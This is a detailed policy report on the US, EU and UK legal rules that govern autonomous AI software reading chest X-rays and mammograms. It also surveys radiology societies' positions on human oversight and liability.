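The FDA rejected the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026. It argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency could not legally grant it, as Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports. Carey's account of the letter gives several reasons:

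- An earlier clearance shows that one device met the standard. It does not show that the manufacturer would use suitable methods for the next one.
- The types of software are not interchangeable. Testing whether software finds a lesion requires different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that a radiologist has pointed out.
- The petition let manufacturers judge the risk and design their own monitoring, but gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.
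- Users cannot be relied on to notice when a change has made a device less safe or effective.

The last reason matters most for human oversight. When the FDA considers exempting a Class II device, it asks whether users would readily detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or whether the change would not materially increase the risk. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would see such changes in the images. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition may remain unknown until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, a physician often needs a biopsy to be certain whether the software is right.

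The FDA therefore has device classes that rely on a clinician to make the decision, but it does not treat the clinician as a substitute for testing the software. A radiologist can catch some errors but may be unable to tell that an update has raised the software's miss rate from 5% to 8%, because measuring a miss rate requires many patients whose diagnoses are known.

The letter also disclosed that, over several years, the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) submission under one detection or diagnosis product code. Problems with the testing methods or results contributed to each hold, even though many of the manufacturers had earlier authorisations. The FDA saw this as evidence that experienced manufacturers still need review, whereas Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, took it as a sign that the FDA's expectations should be re-examined.

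The figure alone cannot settle the argument, because a hold may result from a dangerous flaw or from an unclear requirement. It would help to know how often the holds led manufacturers to correct a product or narrow its use. Harrison.ai itself complains that the FDA does not systematically track products whose scope is narrowed during review.

The company now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without it. The company argues that clinicians routinely verify the software's recommendations. The College made a similar suggestion for exempted devices with qualified users. Tests of the software alone would not show whether clinicians correct its errors or adopt them.

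### Mammograms must have an interpreting physician

The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 sets national standards for mammography and requires that a physician interpret mammograms. FDA regulations under the Act require these physicians to have a state licence and specific training. To stay qualified, they must normally interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. Each written report must name the physician who interpreted the images.

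The requirement that a physician interpret mammograms is separate from device authorisation. If a product like Vara's obtained FDA approval to clear normal mammograms, an American facility still could not issue the product's result as the final report without a physician's interpretation. The FDA can approve alternatives to its own mammography standards, but the physician requirement is in the statute, so removing it would probably take an act of Congress.

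The change would also have a larger effect in the United States than in Europe. American screening programmes usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so software that replaced that reader would leave no radiologist reading it. The German programme in which researchers studied Vara's software uses two, so one would remain.

Autonomous software could also make it harder for radiologists to meet the experience requirement. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms a year and software removes 56.7% of them, the share that Vara's software tagged as normal in the German study. The radiologist would then read about 870 in two years, below the minimum of 960. Clinics could give the remaining mammograms to fewer radiologists, but that would be hard for a rural practice with only one or two.

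### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays separately for taking an image and for interpreting it. Its regulations require a physician to personally provide the interpretation and a written report to go into the patient's hospital record. The legal definition of screening mammography also includes a physician's interpretation of the results. If software reported a chest X-ray and no physician read the image, nobody could properly bill Medicare for a physician's interpretation.

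Signing the report would not solve the problem if the physician had not looked at the image. A radiologist who billed for hundreds of software-written reports without opening the images would be claiming payment for work nobody had done, and could face a case under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

Hospitals that take Medicare patients must also meet conditions for their radiology services. A radiologist must supervise services that use X-rays, and practitioners must sign the reports of their own interpretations. However, the hospital's medical staff decide which tests need a radiologist's specialised knowledge, so an emergency physician may interpret a chest X-ray in some hospitals. The requirement for a physician is therefore clearer than the requirement for a radiologist.

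Some payment rules can change without new legislation. Medicare already pays for autonomous retinal examinations under a separate billing code. It could create a similar payment for chest X-rays, but it would have to decide who gets paid for supervising the software. The American College of Radiology (ACR) points out that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, even when a radiologist reads every image.

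### State laws

States license people, but not software, to practise medicine, which their laws generally define to include diagnosing disease. California, for example, makes it an offence to diagnose a patient without a medical licence or other legal authority. Whether a hospital breaks such a law by releasing a software diagnosis probably depends on whether a licensed physician ordered the test and took responsibility for the result. American clinics already use IDx-DR in this way, which suggests that state licensing laws allow at least some autonomous tests.

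Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients that they use it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has required further disclosure to patients since January 2026.

Texas's duty to review records created with AI would bar a practitioner from passing on an AI report that nobody had read. The duty may not require anyone to look at the image, since a family doctor who read only the software's one-line report would have reviewed such a record.

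Three recent California laws address AI in health care, and none imposes a general duty to review diagnostic output:

- Assembly Bill 3030 covers messages to patients about their health that generative AI has written. Providers must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.
- Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care when none is.
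- Senate Bill 1120 applies to health insurers. A physician or other qualified professional, not software, must decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

The first of these laws gives hospitals a reason to review messages, but lets them send unreviewed ones if they include a disclaimer. It may not apply to a classifier that selects the standard sentence "no abnormality found", because the classifier does not generate new text.

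Illinois has gone further in psychotherapy, where a 2025 law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions. States can therefore require a human decision directly.

### What a hospital may do today

A hospital may use authorised software to alert a radiologist sooner to a suspicious chest X-ray. This can help with scans that would otherwise wait. In *How California should watch medical AI*, Golshani describes opening outpatient scans left in the queue and finding appendicitis, hip fractures and bleeding inside the skull that the ordering clinicians had not expected. He says such cases are uncommon. Software could flag some of them, but a physician would still read every scan in the queue.

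A hospital may not treat current detection or triage software as authorised to report normal chest X-rays on its own. Federal law generally lets physicians use a legally marketed device outside its label for their own patients, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. That freedom belongs to a practitioner treating a patient, so a hospital would have difficulty relying on it if software released reports automatically and no practitioner had made a decision about the patient's film. The hospital would also have no physician's interpretation to bill to Medicare, and it could face claims under state licensing law or from patients whose disease was missed.

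The rules allow more in research than in routine care. A hospital can run software in the background on chest X-rays that radiologists read as usual, and count the abnormal films it would have cleared. The hospital would generally need an ethics board's approval and patients' consent to release the software's reports in a trial without a radiologist reading the films, and the FDA's permission if the study posed a significant risk.

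A hospital may use software to help a physician find and assess suspicious areas on a mammogram. One example is MammoScreen 2.0, which the FDA cleared in November 2021, according to Innolitics. A qualified physician must still interpret the images, including those the software classifies as normal, and the hospital must put that physician's name on the report.

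## What do European and British rules require?

A CE mark lets a manufacturer sell autonomous diagnostic software throughout the European Union, but it does not entitle a hospital to use the software without a human reading the images. From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require human oversight of such software, though not a human reader for every case. For X-rays and mammograms, the strictest rules usually come from radiation law and screening guidelines, which differ between countries. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its radiation regulations require an evaluation of every X-ray.

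### What manufacturers must build in

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must check it before sale. ChestLink and Vara's mammography product both needed this check.

Article 14 requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column applies the list to a hospital where software reports normal chest X-rays.

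| What Article 14 requires | An example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice unexpected performance | Notice that the software is clearing 25% of films instead of the usual 16% |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Re-read a cleared film without assuming that it must be normal |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understand that "normal" describes the film and does not mean that the patient is healthy |
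| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Open a cleared film and correct the report |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | Send all new films to radiologists |

A stop button is only useful if the hospital has people to take over. Suppose the software clears 1,630 films a month and a radiologist needs two minutes to read each one. Stopping the software would add about 54 hours of radiologists' work a month. A department that had cut its staff to match the software's output could still stop it, but its backlog would grow.

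### What hospitals must do

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its main duties:

- It must use the system according to the manufacturer's instructions.
- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
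- It must monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if it has reason to think that use under the instructions may create a risk.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

An IT manager who monitors the software's figures but needs a committee's approval to switch it off would probably not have the authority that overseers must be given.

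Keeping logs for only six months would be too short for breast screening. German women attend screening every two years, so a cancer may appear 18 months after the software has cleared a mammogram. If the hospital had deleted its logs by then, it could not check which version of the software read the image or what score it gave. The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a screening programme should probably keep them for at least two years.

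Article 26 requires hospitals to tell patients about software that triages emergency patients, but not about most diagnostic software. The duty applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which also covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Hospitals may organise their own staff, but they must carry out the oversight measures that the manufacturer specifies. If the instructions require radiologists to re-read one in 50 cleared films, the hospital must arrange this. If the instructions require only monthly monitoring, Article 26 does not add a review of each film. The manufacturer therefore strongly influences how closely people supervise its product.

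### Does the AI Act forbid autonomous diagnosis?

The text of the EU AI Act does not support the claim, made by some writers on medical AI, that Article 14 forbids autonomous systems because it requires human oversight. Article 5 does not prohibit autonomous diagnosis, and Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That wording would make little sense if high-risk systems could have no autonomy.

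Article 14 does require people to check each result in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for diagnoses.

The best argument for a ban is that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to override the output "in any particular situation". A radiologist who never sees a cleared film has no reason to override its report, so this ability could be meaningless in practice. But manufacturers must provide it only "as appropriate and proportionate", and being able to reopen a film does not mean having to reopen every film. To make the ability meaningful, a hospital would need a way to find cleared films worth reopening, such as having radiologists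 re-read a sample or look again whenever a family doctor questions a normal report.

The certificates for ChestLink and Vara's product are also evidence against the claim, because they show that notified bodies accept autonomous reporting under medical device law. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both certificates were issued before Article 14 of the AI Act applied and do not show what oversight the Act will require.

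Data protection law comes closer to banning autonomous reporting. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. A normal report that ends a patient's investigation could be such a decision. Exceptions include explicit consent and national laws that contain suitable safeguards. A hospital planning to release reports that no clinician has read would therefore need to establish which exception it is relying on.

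### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Some products may be exempt even after that date, because under the transitional rule in Article 111, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore be using two similar chest X-ray products when only the newer one had to meet Article 14.

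### Whether medical devices will stay under the Act

The Act lists EU product laws in Annex I. Medical devices are in Section A of that annex, so they must meet all the high-risk requirements. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU has to bring in AI requirements for them through the product laws themselves.

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law, the *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025). Under this plan, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements into account when writing further rules for devices, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, Medical Device Network reports.

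The campaign group Health Action International opposed it. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the duties that go with it. Replacement safeguards would depend on later legislation and standards, with no guarantee of when they would arrive or what they would cover.

The industry association MedTech Europe wants the AI requirements written into device law, so that the bodies that already assess a device's clinical safety also assess its AI. Its paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* acknowledges a legitimate concern that, for a period, neither set of rules might clearly apply. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Patients would lose little protection if the EU wrote an equivalent of Article 14 into device law before removing devices from Section A. If it removed them first, there might be no explicit duty of human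 oversight for several years.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the move when they agreed the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, so devices stayed in Section A. As a compromise, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, according to Gleiss Lutz. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the deal fully exempts machinery from the Act's direct application.

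The question is still open because the wider revision of device law is not finished. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and device law both impose on AI devices, and asks the Commission for tailored rules instead. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could begin negotiations with the Council.

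TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks. Until the EU adopts a new law, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 are still due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

### Rule 11 and the risk of a wrong decision

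The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 classifies most diagnostic software by how much harm could result from the decisions people make with it.

| What a decision based on the software may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| A serious deterioration in health, or a surgical intervention | IIb |
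| Less serious harm, where the software informs diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Software that monitors the body has separate criteria, and most other software is in Class I.

Rule 11 does not classify software by whether a clinician reviews its output. The EU's guidance on the rule matches Category IV on the international regulators' grid to Class III, Category III to Class IIb, and the two lower categories to Class IIa. Software that flags a suspected brain bleed and software that by itself diagnoses a serious but not critical condition are both in Category III, so both can be Class IIb.

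Autonomous software can be in Class IIb if a wrong result would probably cause serious harm but not death or permanent damage. For example, a missed shadow on a chest X-ray may delay treatment until the patient returns with worse symptoms. The classification is a matter of judgement, since the shadow could be a cancer that becomes incurable during the delay. It also depends on the intended patients, so the case for Class III would be stronger for software that cleared X-rays of emergency patients with suspected collapsed lungs than for software limited to outpatients.

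A product's class mainly determines how closely the notified body examines the product and how often the manufacturer must report on its safety. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a Class IIb certificate how much human review a product needs.

The Commission's proposal would change Rule 11 so that diagnostic software generally starts in Class I, with higher classes for more serious harm. Gleiss Lutz warns that the wording might still put software in Class IIa merely because people use it in "non-serious situations". Software that moved to Class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would usually also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. Autonomous cancer screening would probably stay in a higher class because a missed cancer can cause serious harm.

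The proposal would also reduce some checks after sale. Manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of every year. Certificates could last indefinitely instead of for up to five years, though notified bodies would still review products periodically. Fewer safety reports would be a particular drawback for autonomous software, because no radiologist is there to notice its errors in daily work.

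### What the MDR leaves open

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* found that the MDR does not specifically require human oversight. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, provide clinical evidence, explain remaining risks in the instructions and monitor their products after sale.

A radiologist may still be essential to a product's safety case. Suppose software misses 5% of abnormal films and its manufacturer expects radiologists to catch most of these errors. The manufacturer would have to describe the radiologist's review in the instructions and show that the software and radiologist together were safe. The MDR would not require a radiologist for a product that missed so few abnormalities that its manufacturer could show it was safe without one.

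### Radiation law

The EU's radiation protection directive, Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom, requires every medical exposure to ionising radiation, such as an X-ray, to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. The practitioner must be a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take on that responsibility. Under the directive, this responsibility includes justifying the exposure beforehand and evaluating its outcome.

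The directive does not explicitly require the practitioner to look at every image. A country could argue that a radiologist takes responsibility for the evaluation by choosing the software, setting its limits and supervising its results. It could also decide that only a person can evaluate an image. Member states carry out the directive through their own laws, so neighbouring countries may allow different uses of the same certified software.

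These rules do not cover magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound or photographs, none of which use ionising radiation. They also do not cover blood tests or tissue slides. Software that clears retinal photographs therefore faces one fewer legal obstacle than software that clears chest X-rays, even if the two are equally accurate.

The AI Act's recitals, which explain the law, exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A laboratory autoverification rule that holds every potassium result above 6.2 mmol/L would not count as AI, but a model that used past decisions to learn which results to release probably would. If that model was a diagnostic device that needed a notified body's assessment under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would apply to it.

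### A mammogram in Germany

Suppose, for example, that a screening unit in Berlin buys Vara's software to report clearly normal mammograms by itself. The CE mark allows Vara to sell the software for that purpose, and the AI Act does not forbid it.

German radiation law is stricter. Under the Radiation Protection Act, clinics may X-ray healthy people to look for disease only if a government ordinance permits that type of screening, as one does for breast screening. The Federal Joint Committee, which decides what Germany's public health insurers cover, sets the breast screening programme's detailed rules, which require two physicians to read each mammogram independently.

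The unit therefore cannot leave a mammogram unread, even if the software classifies it as normal with high confidence. It can use the software as the radiologists in the PRAIM study did, with two physicians still reading every mammogram.

The rule largely determines how much work the software can save. Current German rules require two physicians to read every mammogram, so 1,000 mammograms need 2,000 readings even with the software. If nobody read the 56.7% that the software tagged as normal in PRAIM, and two physicians read each of the others, the total would fall to 866 readings. With one physician for each of the others, the minimum under Vara's certificate, it would fall to 433.

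To allow autonomous reporting in the programme, the Federal Joint Committee would have to change its rules, and the government might have to change the ordinance. The public insurers' contracts with physicians would also need new terms, because the insurers pay physicians for reading mammograms.

The rules for an ordinary chest X-ray are less explicit. A physician with training in radiation protection must decide beforehand that the examination is justified, and the hospital must record the finding. No rule requires two readers. But German insurance law reserves medical treatment for physicians, so a hospital that released software reports would have to say which physician took responsibility for them. Naming the treating doctor would be unconvincing if that doctor had received only the words "no abnormality", because nobody would have examined the image.

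### The British duty to evaluate every exposure

Great Britain kept its radiation rules after leaving the EU. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, require the employer, such as a hospital trust, to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. Northern Ireland has similar regulations.

The evaluator does not have to be a radiologist. In many hospitals, specially trained radiographers report X-rays, and a surgeon in a fracture clinic may evaluate a patient's film if the hospital's procedures allow it. IR(ME)R assigns such tasks to "operators", adequately trained people whom the employer has entitled to carry them out.

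Nash and colleagues consider autonomous reporting unlawful in the UK. Their view fits the structure of the regulations, since an employer can train and entitle a person but not a program. The regulations also describe evaluation as interpreting the outcome of an exposure, and a named radiologist who adopted the software's normal reports as their own evaluations without opening the images would not have done that.

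When software reports a patient's chest X-ray as normal, the hospital can meet its duty without a radiologist if an emergency doctor looks at the film and records a conclusion, provided that the hospital's procedures entitle the doctor to do this. If a family doctor receives the software's report but never sees the film, no person has evaluated the exposure.

IR(ME)R does not apply to photographs of the skin, so it does not stop the skin-lesion software DERM from ruling out cancer without a dermatologist's review.

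### The National Commission's recommendations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its report on 10 September 2026, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

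The National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommends staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would first operate under close supervision and strict limits, then receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that early use could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

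Chest X-ray software could, for example, begin by labelling films for radiologists to read. It could then release normal reports for a narrow group of outpatients, while radiologists re-read every cleared film within a day. The MHRA could later allow the hospital to re-read only a sample. These stages would supply the follow-up evidence that studies of old films lack.

The Commission considered a similar approach for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, minutes of a meeting before the final report record a proposal that oversight of such systems should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals. A system would have to prove its ability over time before taking on more complex work, as a trainee does.

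The comparison with a trainee has limits. A consultant can ask a trainee to explain a decision, and a trainee who reads chest X-rays well is likely to recognise an unfamiliar kind of image. Good results on outpatients give less assurance about performance in intensive care when the reader is software than when it is a trainee. A staged scheme for software would therefore need separate evidence for each new group of patients or type of scanner.

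The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a product's working life. According to HTN, its recommendations include more regular performance reports and ways for manufacturers to report declining performance. Manufacturers could also get planned changes authorised in advance, similar to the American change control plans.

Many AI products in the UK are in Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The Commission found that this leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, and that some products may need more scrutiny before use. Britain's device regulations come from older EU directives, so software that needs a notified body under Rule 11 can be in Class I in Great Britain.

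Under the British proposals, manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would share responsibility after a product is sold. Contracts would set out each side's risk controls, and health departments would develop a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a product. This is partly meant to keep frontline staff from bearing the full burden of making AI safe. The EU divides responsibility similarly but by statute, with the manufacturer's duties in Article 14 and the hospital's in Article 26. A small British hospital may lack the expertise and bargaining power to secure good contract terms.

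The recommendations leave some uncertainty about autonomous diagnosis. Staged authorisation could allow a product to work with less supervision as evidence accumulates. But Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and that the recommendations deliver this. A product that reported normal X-rays without a human reader would replace a clinician for those X-rays.

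The MHRA also could not create a fully autonomous stage for X-rays just by authorising the device, because the duty to evaluate each exposure comes from IR(ME)R. The government would have to amend those regulations or establish that supervised software can meet them.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare is an advisory body, so its report does not change the law. When the report was published, the Commission (2026) stated that a separate cross-government response would follow, and the MHRA gave no date beyond "in due course".

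## What do doctors and patients ask for, and who is liable for errors?

Radiologists' organisations in North America, Europe, Britain and Australasia want qualified people to stay involved in diagnosis, and surveys suggest that most patients do too. Some of these organisations have said what evidence could justify less supervision.

If software wrongly reports a film as normal and no radiologist has read it, a harmed patient would have to seek compensation mainly from the hospital or the manufacturer. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants manufacturers of autonomous systems to accept liability for such errors. Most other professional guidance assumes a physician has made the decision.

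### From "not yet" to conditions

On 30 June 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging that February, the American College of Radiology and Radiological Society of North America (2020) sent the agency their comments. They opposed software that would identify normal examinations or rule out critical diseases by itself, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Scanners and imaging methods vary widely between hospitals, and the societies saw no reliable way to check that an algorithm kept performing well over time.

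They asked the FDA not to create a regulatory route for autonomous software until hospitals had used existing products more widely under supervision. They also said that future autonomous software would have to be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, including in using the patient's context and noticing secondary findings.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the societies cited a survey in which 95% of radiologists said they would not use AI unless a physician also read the images. Their answers applied to the AI products of 2020, when only 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice.

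The societies did support one kind of autonomous software, which would look for conditions such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and send the results to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings are easily overlooked in their reports. If the software missed a case of osteoporosis, the patient would be no worse off than without it, as long as a radiologist still read the scan. False alarms could still lead to unnecessary tests.

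By January 2024, the discussion had moved on to the conditions for autonomy. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) presented the shared views of five radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The societies wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to require more evidence and a longer record of real-world use for more autonomous systems. They suspected that AI would need human supervision "for some time" even to declare a scan normal.

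Under their conditions, a hospital would have to set up continuous monitoring before introducing an autonomous system. Staff would have to know how the system typically fails, be able to switch it off quickly, and be able to find out afterwards what it had done.

Brady and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring would allow some harm, because a system may keep issuing wrong results until there are enough data to reveal the problem. To get earlier warnings, they suggested checking whether each new image resembles the training data, or comparing the outputs of several models. A second model trained on similar images would help less, since both models might miss the same faint shadow.

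The five societies also raised the problem of places with few radiologists. A patient there may have to choose between a report from software and waiting weeks for any report, so a rule that protects patients in a well-staffed hospital could leave others without a diagnosis. They did not settle how to balance access against quality.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) took a firmer position later that year. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates a "human in the loop approach". RANZCR (2024) wrote in an overview of its policy that professionals must remain involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". Its president, John Slavotinek, who had also worked on the five-society statement, asked members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

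Read literally, the College's position would not change if software became more accurate. But a radiologist can be "involved" by reading every film or by supervising a system that reads them, and the overview does not specify which.

### Current positions

In February 2025, the European Society of Radiology set out its views on the EU AI Act in *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025). It said that medical devices which may affect patients' outcomes need oversight by radiologists or similarly trained imaging experts. The society included software that only reorders the reading list, because it can influence decisions and may put some groups of patients ahead of others.

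The Society also called for research on mental load in healthcare to set thresholds for human oversight. Such research could show, for example, how many AI results a radiologist can check in an hour before the checks become unreliable. The Society wants regular training so that radiologists keep the skills they need to disagree with the software.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in the UK, but accepted that it could in time play a greater role in diagnosis. The College believes that the evidence required should increase with the software's autonomy and its potential effect on patients. It also wants the effects on training and workflow dealt with before hospitals introduce a system.

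The Royal College of Radiologists has practical reasons for caution. In its 2024 census, 69% of radiology departments were using AI, but 56% reported no effect on their workload and 37% reported an increase. Checking and monitoring the software takes time. The College therefore wants a single national monitoring system where clinicians can report errors and get warnings about problems found elsewhere. Such reporting would work less well for autonomous software, because no radiologist would be looking at the films it misread.

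Separate draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, assumes that radiologists will continue to issue every report. They would have to verify any report drafted by a language model. The draft also recommends letting trainees hide the software's marks until they have formed their own opinion of the image.

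The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine produced the first American practice parameter on imaging AI. The College's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, 2026). Under the College's rules, it takes effect on 1 October 2026.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that only "qualified end-users" work with AI. These are licensed practitioners who could interpret the images without the software, are trained to use it, and can judge whether its output is valid. The College advises against communicating or permanently storing an AI result unless a qualified user has made it part of the normal reporting process.

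A hospital that let software send out normal reports by itself would go against this advice. However, the parameter has no section on autonomous reading and, like the College's other practice parameters, is not a legal standard of care. It also leaves room for practices to use triage software for diagnosis if they make an informed decision to use it "off-label".

| Organisation | Position on autonomous use | Who should supervise | What could justify more autonomy |
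|---|---|---|---|
| ACR and RSNA, 2020 | Opposed it for interpreting images | Physicians | Proof that software is as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces |
| Five societies, 2024 | Expected a need for human supervision "for some time" | Trained staff who can switch the system off | More evidence, a real-world record and continuous monitoring |
| RANZCR, 2024 | People must stay involved in decisions | Qualified health professionals | Greater accuracy alone would not |
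| European Society of Radiology, 2025 | Devices that may affect outcomes need expert oversight | Radiologists or similarly trained imaging experts | Wants large clinical studies, and research to set oversight thresholds |
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2026 | Not yet permissible or well supported | Radiologists | Evidence in proportion to autonomy and effect on patients |
| American College of Radiology, 2026 | Advises against sending results that no qualified user has handled | Licensed users who can read the images without AI | Sets no conditions |

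The first principle of the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health is that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The guidance recommends maintaining this control through "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate AI and people supervise it at critical points in its development and use. A programme of monitoring and sampling could meet that description without a radiologist reading every film, although under a strict interpretation each normal report would count as a medical decision.

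### The New York dispute

Some hospital leaders want humans to read fewer images now. Mitchell Katz, a physician, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. Its 11 hospitals serve more than a million people a year, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. At a panel discussion on 25 March 2026, he said his system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI at once if regulatory obstacles were overcome.

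Katz's main argument was cost. Rising demand for imaging has made radiologists more expensive (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*). He suggested that radiologists read only the screening mammograms that AI flags as abnormal (Futurism). He also said AI was now "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers (Semafor, *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI*, 2026).

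Radiologists and other doctors objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, predicted that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in Katz's hospitals, supported technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

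The German PRAIM study somewhat supports Katz's plan and is hard to reconcile with Suhail's prediction, since radiologists found very few cancers among the mammograms the software had tagged as normal. But about 42% of the mammograms in PRAIM were neither tagged as normal nor among the most suspicious. If "flagged as abnormal" meant only the most suspicious ones, Katz's plan would leave many uncertain mammograms unread, and PRAIM does not show that this would be safe.

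Radiologists also took part in both PRAIM and the Swedish MASAI trial, so neither shows that AI alone is better than people at spotting breast cancers.

Futurism cites a Stanford study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, as evidence against Katz. It found that general-purpose AI models could score well on chest X-ray tests without receiving the images, and would describe findings on films they had not been given. This is a good reason to distrust a fluent draft report from such a model, but it reveals little about specialised software that scores mammograms.

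Federal law requires a physician to interpret mammograms, so New York could not allow the mammography plan by changing its own rules. State officials would have more influence over chest X-rays.

Both sides have a financial interest, since hospitals would save on salaries and radiologists earn money by reading images. There is also reason to be cautious about predictions of job losses. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but Semafor reports that their number in the United States has since grown.

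### What patients say

In polling commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology in some capacity, provided there was sufficient clinical oversight. The result is hard to apply to autonomous reporting because respondents may have had different ideas of "sufficient". One person might have imagined a radiologist checking every film, and another a team reviewing the software's performance each month.

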